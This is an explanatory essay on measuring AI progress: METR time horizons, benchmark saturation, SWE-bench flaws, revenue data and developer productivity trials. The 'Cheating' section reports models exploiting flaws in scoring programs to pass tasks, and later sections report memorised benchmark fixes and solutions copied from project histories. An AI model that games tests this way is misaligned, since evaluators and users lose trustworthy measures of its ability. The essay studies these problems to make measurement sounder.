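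A constant lag of 18 months would affect predictions of when AI will automate research, but it would not mean that AI was improving more slowly than the benchmarks suggest. Naam says the lag is growing. He says OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict, and fell far behind the pace in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly automates its own development.

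OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check over a slightly longer period. The table applies the earlier calculation to March as well as October.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

Over the same seven months, a benchmark horizon that doubled every 3.7 months would have grown 3.8-fold. The gap therefore widened at both success rates, but much more at 80%, the rate Naam chose. At 50%, the horizon at OpenAI doubled about every five months, which is still fast.

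The 80% result is fragile because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than those in either group. If agents had succeeded at 33% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would have been steeper and the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes instead of 16, so slightly worse performance would have looked like faster growth. OpenAI's charts cover more than these two task lengths, so Naam's own estimate may be less sensitive, but the 50% figures are still the safer basis for measuring growth.

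Changes in what researchers ask agents to do are harder to correct for. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports OpenAI's warning that staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved. In its September report, OpenAI had already found that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer work. If a three-hour task in October was typically harder than one in March, the success rates understate how much the agents improved.

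This effect would not need to be large. October's agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks they were given that month. If they could have completed 52% of the tasks of that length that researchers were delegating in March, with a matching improvement on longer tasks, the 50% horizon would have kept pace with the benchmarks. For the 80% horizon to have kept pace, they would have needed to complete about 63%.

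The mix of tasks could also have shifted in the agents' favour. Between January and August, agents did notably more work on technical help and on monitoring training runs, the areas where they now succeed most often. If researchers learned what agents were good at and gave them more of it, the average would have risen even if the models had not improved. A fixed set of real research tasks, repeated every few months with new models, would separate these effects, but OpenAI has not published one.

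The benchmark trend itself looks more robust. ErnestScribbler found that METR's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, even though the time horizons changed a lot. The measured doubling time could still be wrong if METR assigned stronger programmers to the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

METR found that progress at Anthropic has doubled in pace. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, treats that finding as confirmation of what was already obvious. The main public figure behind it comes from Anthropic's own benchmark index, so Naam's critics can't use it to rebut an objection to benchmarks. Naam complains that Anthropic has not published task data as detailed as OpenAI's. Without such data, outsiders can't tell whether the success of Anthropic's agents at real research has risen as fast as their benchmark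 scores.

### Why agents that often fail can still be useful

An agent with a 46% success rate can save time if its work is quick to check. Suppose a task takes a researcher 3 hours, and checking the agent's attempt takes 15 minutes. A researcher who tries the agent first always spends the 15 minutes, and 54% of the time must then do the whole task by hand. The average is just under 1.9 hours, a saving of more than a third. At this success rate, trying the agent saves time whenever checking takes less than 46% of the time needed to do the task.

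But checking is not always quick. TechRadar reports that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct. If checking took an hour and a half in this example, the researcher would be better off not using the agent.

OpenAI's researchers behave as if agents are usually worth the help they need. By October, agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, and more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer for computing power was 30%. These were hypothetical choices by people who build the product, but they suggest that success without help is too strict a measure of usefulness.

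They also fit the finding that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. Even if an agent can't choose a research direction, it can run many more experiments for a researcher. Staff working on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and said models helped carry them out. Some pretraining staff said they had developed solutions jointly with an agent.

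### Revenue as a sign of usefulness

Commercial data avoid some of the problems of benchmarks because customers decide what is worth paying for. Richard Hanania, a writer who regards AI as a normal technology, cites Naam's chart in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* and prefers market indicators to capability trends. Todd, who expects much faster change, also likes revenue because it is the hardest measure to game. He found that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026.

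The apparent acceleration in those figures could arise without any company's growth rate rising. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share rose. For example, if one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows 3.5-fold a year while another starts at 1 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third.

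In the first three months of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew at a rate that would multiply it 81-fold in a year. Todd thinks this pace is unlikely to last because there is not enough computing power to support so much extra use. Even much slower growth would be hard to explain if AI had improved only on tests.

Revenue is weaker evidence that the models are improving faster. Revenue can keep growing after a technology stops improving, as more customers discover it and existing customers find more uses for it. Agents also use far more computation than chatbots do, so a customer's bill can rise faster than the value of the work.

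## How long a task AI can complete on its own

The length of task that AI can complete on its own doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, and METR's latest estimate of the doubling time is about 3.6 months. METR's chart of these time horizons has become the most closely watched evidence on the pace of AI progress. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes researchers and Wall Street investors searching the chart for signs that the boom is speeding up or fading. The growth rate has held up fairly well under criticism, but the figures for individual recent models have not. METR's estimates for one mid-2026 model range from 11 hours to more than 270.

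A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, though it is often mistaken for how long an AI spends working. A model with a 12-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person 12 hours, but it might finish in 20 minutes. Conversely, an agent can run for a week on a job that a person would finish in a day.

### From human times to a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 66 take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, 97 take between a minute and 30 hours, and 7 are machine-learning research problems rated at eight hours each. One three-second task is to pick out which of four file names belongs to a shell script. A nine-minute task is to repair the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies by a factor of 30.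 A program scores every result.

METR then timed people on the same tasks. Its testers had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They knew the field but had never seen the specific project. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. METR defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person takes 1 hour and another takes 4, the task counts as 2 hours long. For 21 tasks without a human attempt, METR's researchers estimated the time.

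Each model attempts each task about eight times. Some tasks give a score instead of a pass or fail, so METR sets a pass mark for these that represents human performance. On the machine-learning research problems, for example, a model has to match the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. METR also gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so a task in a family of nine has a third of the weight of a task that stands alone.

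The last step is to fit a curve that relates a model's success to the length of the task:

P(success) = σ(*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*)).

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is the same S-shaped curve that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses. The main difference is that Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the models' scores, while METR bases difficulty on human times. These two measures of difficulty are closely related in METR's data, where the logarithm of human time accounts for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rates.

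### What the curve predicts

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. It then becomes

odds = (*h*/*t*)^*β*.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours. An 80% success rate means odds of 4, and 12 hours is 8 times 1.5 hours, so 8^*β* = 4 and *β* is ⅔. On a 48-hour task, the odds are (12/48)^⅔, or about 0.40, which is a 28% chance of success. The same curve gives these predictions for other lengths:

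| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 95% |
| 1.5 hours | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 48 hours | 28% |
| 167 hours (one working month) | 15% |

The model has no sharp limit at 12 hours, since it fails at some short tasks and should occasionally complete very long ones. The predictions for short and very long tasks depend on the curve having the right shape. Kwa and colleagues say they had too few tasks to measure horizons at success rates as high as 95%, and none of their tasks took a month.

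The 50% success rate is also an average over many tasks. One model could reach it by always solving half of the 12-hour tasks and never solving the other half, and another by having an even chance of solving each one. Both would have the same horizon, but the first would be much more useful to someone who knew which tasks it could do.

### The series from 2019 to 2026

The table combines several editions of METR's estimates. In January, METR (2026) published a larger set of 228 tasks, called Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), and used it to re-estimate the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models in the original series. It left out GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, partly because they would have needed substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools. The table therefore uses the original paper's value for GPT-2.

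| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

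METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the models' time horizons against their release dates. The estimate depends heavily on which release date the fit starts from.

| Edition | Models released | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 2025 | since 2019 | 207 days | 3.4 times |
| TH1.1, January 2026 | since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
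| TH1.1, January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| TH1.1, January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

Kwa and colleagues had already seen hints of the faster pace in early 2025. OpenAI's o3, with a horizon of 110 minutes, was well above their long-run trend line, and they calculated that chance alone would rarely put a model that far above it (*p* = 0.006).

The estimated doubling time of 89 days was probably too short. METR later found an error in its statistical model, and correcting it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, or about a month's progress at that pace. Because the correction mainly affected the newest models, it also lowered the estimated growth rate. In May, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that METR's 80% horizons were doubling every 4.2 months.

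The published estimates show no sign that the doubling time kept shrinking through 2026, as it should have if progress had kept accelerating. They fit the pattern in the Epoch Capabilities Index, with one change of pace around 2024 and a fairly steady rate afterwards. But the estimates come from different sets of tasks and cover different periods, so a moderate speedup or slowdown could go undetected.

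### Longer tasks in the November update

By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the best models could not do. In its February progress report, it described even the enlarged TH1.1 task set as "now nearly saturated" and concluded that extending the method would require longer tasks (METR, 2026). In May it warned that any time-horizon estimate above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it had.

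METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) introduced a new task set, TH2, and a separate capability index, MCI. It puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon in February, then at that rate the most capable models would have reached about 75 hours, or nearly two working weeks, by the date of the report. This is an extrapolation, but it shows why a set whose longest tasks took around 30 hours could no longer measure the most capable models.

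According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR has added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended work. METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding.

Timing people on month-long tasks would be extremely expensive. In the original study, only 286 of the 558 human attempts at tasks longer than a minute succeeded. If half the attempts at month-long tasks also failed, getting three successful times for each of ten tasks would take about 60 attempts and 10,000 hours of skilled work, four times as much as METR's testers did for the original paper. Estimating the times is more practical, but any error in the estimates carries over to the measured time horizon.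 If people would need only half as long as METR estimates for all the longest tasks, a horizon in that range is twice as long as it should be, and the model looks 3.6 months more advanced than it is.

The report covers only public models. It can't settle whether the pace of progress inside Anthropic has doubled, because much of the evidence for that came from models the company had not released.

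### Too few long tasks

TH1.1 has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, up from 14 in the original set, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this is why she doesn't take the 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 literally.

The confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which makes short-term trends almost meaningless. GPT-5 had a horizon of 3.6 hours six months earlier. If the true figure for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, the horizon was doubling every ten and a half months, which would be slower than the trend before 2024. If it was 66 hours, the horizon was doubling every six weeks.

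The interval is lopsided because a test can put a lower limit on a model's ability more easily than an upper one. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, METR has few failures from which to estimate where its success rate drops to 50%, so a few results can move the upper end of the interval a long way. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported the same problem three months earlier, when METR put the upper limit for Opus 4.5 at over 20 hours and said this was probably noise.

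METR replies that the slope is more reliable than any single point, and for the trend over several years this is a good answer. In the original paper, METR drew 10,000 random resamples of the task families, tasks and attempts, and the 95% interval for the doubling time was 166 to 240 days, or about 19% either side of the estimate. The reply is much weaker on whether progress sped up again in 2026, because that depends on the few most recent models, where the measurements are worst.

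### The people who set the times

Witkin objects that the whole chart depends on a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. The chart does measure a task's length by how long people take to do it, and that time varies greatly with who does the work. METR tested this on problems from its own software projects and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained the code. The models succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would predict.

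A model's horizon therefore depends on the kind of worker used to time the tasks. An employer whose staff know the code well should expect AI to replace much shorter stretches of their work than the horizons shown on the chart.

A bias in the testers' times can distort the doubling time only if it changes with the length of the task. If the testers took three times as long as they should have on every task, all the horizons would be three times too long, but the doubling time would still be right. Suppose instead that their times were accurate for one-minute tasks but four times too long for 16-hour tasks, with the error growing smoothly in between. Measured growth from 1 minute to 16 hours would then really be growth from 1 minute to 4 hours, and a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would really be about 4.5 months.

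For the bias to account for the whole speed-up since 2024, it would have to lengthen the doubling time from 3.6 months to 7. That would mean a skilled person could do METR's 16-hour tasks in little more than half an hour. The comparison of contractors and maintainers shows no gap close to that size.

Differences in how researchers estimate the time tasks take humans may change the measured pace of AI progress by a factor of two. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real bug reports, the length of task AI could complete doubled about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The difference may arise because SWE-bench uses estimates of how long someone familiar with the code would need, which METR suspects are too short for the easier problems.

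### Whether every doubling is equally hard

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. It replaced METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a *spline*, a flexible curve that can bend to fit the data. It also used item response theory, the method behind the Epoch index.

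The spline was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, which means that a typical 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 2-minute one. A model that can only just do 2-minute tasks can therefore reach 30-minute tasks with little further improvement. Fithian concludes that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

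This matters a great deal for dating the speed-up. The time horizon of the best models rose from 3.5 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 40 minutes with o1 in December 2024, so it crossed the flat stretch just when progress seems to have accelerated. Some of that acceleration could come from how the time horizon is measured.

The periods on either side of the flat stretch give a fairer comparison. The horizon doubled every 222 days from GPT-2 to GPT-4, when almost all of the growth was below 2 minutes, and about every 102 days from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, when all of it was above 30 minutes. Growth was therefore still faster in the later period after allowing for Fithian's objection, as long as a doubling below 2 minutes is about as hard as one above 30. The interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, but even its lower limit of 5.3 hours would give a doubling time of about 143 days.

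Fithian's estimates predicted the models' successes and failures better than METR's simple curve. He recommends publishing diagnostic plots with the time horizons, particularly as longer tasks are added, because the line may not stay straight at lengths where there is little data.

### Tidy tasks

Witkin's other main complaint is that the tasks are contrived. METR had itself listed many of the ways they differ from ordinary work, and it tried to find out whether those differences affect the trend. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the situation changes while the model works, whether resources are limited and whether the problem is new. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length. But their success rose at a similar pace on both, and METR found no sign that progress on the messier half had levelled off.

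This is a reasonable reply to the claim that the trend exists only on tidy problems. It does not answer Witkin's argument, because even the messiest tasks in the set could be scored by a program. METR acknowledges that progress could be meaningfully slower on the full range of work a software engineer does. The task records that OpenAI has published from its own researchers imply far shorter horizons than METR's chart. Models also did less well on the judgement tasks in METR's November report when no program could check the answer.

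The messiness test supports, at most, a prediction about direction. If AI improves at tidy 10-hour tasks, it will probably also improve at somewhat messier ones, starting from a lower level. The chart can't show how much lower.

### The gap between 50% and 80%

Marcus's objection that a 50% success rate is a low bar applies most strongly to Claude Opus 4.5. On the original edition of METR's tasks, the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, a record at the time, but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. The Decoder pointed out that older models had done about as well at the 80% standard, so anyone who cared about reliability could have concluded that progress had stopped.

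In the 2025 paper, the 80% horizon was typically four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5, it was almost 11 times shorter. A larger gap means a flatter curve, with more failures on short tasks and more successes on long ones than one would expect from the 50% horizon alone. The gap for Opus 4.5 might reflect a real property of the model, or a few odd results on short tasks might have pulled the curve down.

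Results from the next models suggest that the standstill was temporary. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reproduces METR's chart, which shows an 80% horizon of 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Taken literally, the 80% horizon grew almost ninefold in less than five months, after hardly moving for several model generations. Both the jump and the pause before it are probably partly noise.

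Over longer periods, the lengths of task AI can complete with 50% and 80% success have grown at similar rates. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days. The British estimate that the 80% horizon doubles every 4.2 months is also close to METR's recent figures for the 50% horizon.

### Cheating

A model can sometimes pass a task without doing the work, for example by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if such attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider either figure robust.

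The difference is so large partly because the curve is shallow. With the *β* of ⅔ from the earlier example, a model with an 11-hour horizon would pass 44% of its attempts at 16-hour tasks, and a model with a 270-hour horizon would pass 87%. On those assumptions, reclassifying about two attempts in five would be enough to turn a day and a half of human work into nearly seven working weeks. (The real curves may have had different slopes.)

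When a model cheats on a task, counting the attempt as a failure and leaving it out can both distort the measurement. There is a reason to count it as a failure, since a rigged result is worthless to a person who hands a job to an agent. But the model might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure can make it look less capable than it is. If the attempts are left out, the remaining tasks may be too easy, because models may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest.

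The estimated pace depends heavily on which count is used. Compared with Opus 4.6 in February, the strict count for Sol shows no progress in almost five months, while the lenient count shows a doubling roughly every month. METR can reduce the problem by repairing its scoring programs and reading the transcripts of suspicious attempts. Both take more labour as tasks get longer, and a more capable model may find flaws that the task's writers missed.

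### The British series for cybersecurity

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, separately tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete with an 80% success rate. In November 2025, the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which the institute published in May, reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above even the faster trend.

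This is useful but partial support for METR's finding. A different organisation ran the tests on different tasks, but cyber tasks resemble software tasks, and a program can check the results of both. The sharp revision in three months also shows how much a few new models can change the trend in a short series.

The institute also has a test that doesn't need a fitted curve. It counts how many steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network a model completes without help. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports that, with a budget of 10 million tokens per attempt, the average rose from 1.7 steps for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to 9.8 steps for Claude Opus 4.6 eighteen months later.

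With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged about 16 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 with the same number of tokens and was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. In this test, Mythos Preview's gain over Opus 4.6, a model two months older, was about as large as the gain Opus 4.6 got from a tenfold increase in computation.

The steps also vary in how long they take. The best single attempt in the earlier study completed 22 of the 32 steps, but the institute estimated that those would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. The simulated network also had no defenders trying to stop the intruder, so completing the attack there does not show that a model could do the same to a well-protected company.

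## Whether coding gains produce more working software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that developers who adopted the full range of AI coding tools made 180% more commits (saved batches of changes to a program) but published only 30% more new versions of their software. Most coding benchmarks, including METR's software tasks, only measure whether code passes an automated check. Before software is useful, other developers usually have to review it, it has to fit into a larger system, and people have to want it.

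### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench

SWE-bench, long the standard test of AI coding, consists of real problems that developers reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the problem report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to write the change. A program then runs two sets of hidden tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The other already passes and is run again to check that the change has not broken anything else.

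When SWE-bench came out in October 2023, the best model solved about 2% of the problems. In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that engineers had checked for fairness. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page shows Claude Opus 5 solving 97% of them by 1 September 2026, and Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models. Better test software also contributed to the rise. The change log on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page says that the models it retested scored significantly higher after it upgraded its harness and raised its token limits in February 2026.

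That month, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). Most often, the tests required details that were not in the problem report. For example, one problem's tests require a function named "get_annotation", so a correct solution that uses another name fails.

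Those 82 problems are 16% of the benchmark, above the 5% to 10% Epoch AI estimated in June 2025. A model working only from the reports is therefore unlikely to score much above 84%. If Vals AI used all 500 problems, Claude Opus 5 failed 15, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones.

A model could pass some of these by guessing a project's naming habits, but OpenAI also found signs of memorisation. It probed three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the report for some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Its written reasoning on one mentioned a required setting that appeared only in the project's later release notes. The last part of the rise from 2% to 97% is therefore poor evidence of better programming. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because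 models have also improved quickly on newer tests.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some have tests that check so little that an incomplete solution can pass, and others are unfairly hard. A separate audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. If 24% are unsolvable, no model could score above 76% without cheating. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

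### Tests that still separate the best models

Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* now ranks coding agents on three newer benchmarks, which comprise 132 software engineering tasks, 66 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, and 124 technical questions. The best models still differ on FrontierSWE v2. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic reports scores of 69.9% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.3% for Claude Opus 5.5.

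Scores are much lower when the tasks come from the private code of working companies, which models cannot have seen in training. In Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), the best model, Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. The ten tasks include billing, taxes and moving customers between systems. With so few tasks, one unusually hard one can lower a model's score by up to 10 points.

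A larger test led by researchers at Alibaba uses 273 requests from real coding sessions. Arab48's *رغم تقدمها* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra met 69.9% of the requirements on average but met every requirement in only 26.4% of tasks. The tasks have between eight and nine requirements each. If Astra's failures had been spread evenly and at random, it would have completed only about 5% of the tasks, so its failures must be concentrated in some tasks.

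The researchers chose requests that had given users trouble, such as those they had to rephrase repeatedly, so the low scores don't measure how often agents fail at ordinary requests. Progress on these difficult requests has still been fast, since GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, completed only 14.3%. A small improvement can also make a big practical difference. Astra met only 3.8 percentage points more of the requirements than Claude Opus 5, but it completed 44% more tasks.

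### Code that passes the tests but not the reviewers

In open-source projects, a developer submits a change as a *pull request* (PR), and a maintainer decides whether to merge it into the main code. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems from three projects, without being told who had written them. They would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions.

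To adjust the scores, METR mixed the models' solutions with human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these fixes, so METR treated 68% as a full score. A model whose solutions they accepted 34% of the time would therefore score 50%. On this scale, the models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. Some solutions broke other code or did not fix the problem, while others worked but were badly written.

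The models had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer could revise a rejected change. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The study is also only weak evidence that useful ability is growing more slowly than test scores. The maintainers' score rose more slowly than the automatic one by 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5). Among models that led the field at release, the difference was 4.1 points (standard error 12.1).

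Even a merged change may not work as intended. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that agents wrote to make programs run faster. In five projects, maintainers merged 41% of the agents' changes and 80% of those written by people. This comparison favors people, who often merged their own work. Counting only merges by someone other than the author, the rates were 39% for agents and 35% for people. When the researchers measured 30 of the agents' merged changes, nine either brought no significant gain or made the program slower on its main workload.

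### Trials with experienced developers

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to test whether AI saved developers time. Sixteen experienced developers worked through 246 tasks on their own open-source projects, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers believed it had sped them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR’s developer productivity research*).

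METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI among the ten developers who had taken part before, and 4% less among the newcomers. Both confidence intervals include zero. METR (2026) considers the results unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speedup, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have deterred more people.

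Researchers can miss most of the time AI saves if developers keep a few tasks out of a trial. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for two of them and saves 5% on the rest. AI would save 14% overall, but researchers would measure only 5% if the developer kept those two tasks out of the trial.

The same bias may have affected the first trial. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he had left out important or daunting tasks because he might have had to do them without AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* explores how large the bias could be in the second trial. Under assumptions chosen to favour a large benefit, it estimates a speedup of 20%, compared with METR's overall estimate of 6%.

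Task times have also become harder to interpret. Developers now often run an agent on one task while they work on another, so the hours they record for a task don't show how much they finish in a day. METR still thinks recent models speed developers up.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. Ten months later, the number of pull requests written per active developer was 2.09 times what it had been. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests to estimate how much of this increase came from AI.

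Developers started using AI at different times, which made a *difference-in-differences* comparison possible. This method compares each developer's change in output with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. If one developer's output rises by 50% after adopting AI while those colleagues' output rises by 20%, the estimated effect is a 25% increase (1.5/1.2 = 1.25). The comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced everyone equally, such as the target.

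The main estimate was that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use the company had reached by April 2026. Output rose about 12% immediately on adoption, and the rest of the gain came as developers used AI more. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two methods that compared adopters only with colleagues who had not yet adopted AI gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that those methods count some of AI's effect as part of the general rise in output in early 2026.

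The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the number of pull requests that added features rose at least as fast as the total, so developers did not reach the target just by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the study did not measure the value of the added code. The company also did not limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues regard their estimate as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

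The study can't show whether better models caused the gains to grow. Each new model arrived while developers were already using AI more, and a made-up release date in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

### From commits to releases

Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when fewer people used AI, and compared how the two developers' output changed. The study covers autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that finish a task without supervision. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

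| Measure of output | Multiple of output without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gains shrink at every stage because people still do much of the later work, and extra code is a poor substitute for it. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the *elasticity of substitution*, which Demirer and colleagues estimate at 0.25. With equal weights, chosen here for simplicity, a single stage would then have the output

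*Y* = (½*X*^(−3) + ½*H*^(−3))^(−1/3),

where *X* is the code coming in and *H* is human work, both starting at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Multiplying it by ten raises output by only 26%, which is almost the maximum. If people could also do 1.5 times as much of their part, output would rise by 89%.

Each generation of tools has still increased software releases. Autocomplete alone raised them by 10%, compared with 30% for all three tools together. The increase in releases is far smaller than the increase in code.

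Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in new apps across the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase on any of the four, and a growing share of them failed to attract even a modest audience. The extra apps may be worse, or people may need more time to find them. The figures leave out software that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

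### Why AI's share of code is not a speedup

Google said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Neither figure measures how much faster the work goes. If AI writes 80% of the code and people write as much as they did before, total output is five times as large, but if AI only replaces code that people would have written anyway, output hasn't changed.

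Even when checking AI's code takes less time than writing it by hand, the overall saving can be small. If developers spent 30% of the working week writing code, AI wrote 80% of that code instantly, and checking it took half as long as writing it by hand, the same work would take 12% less time.

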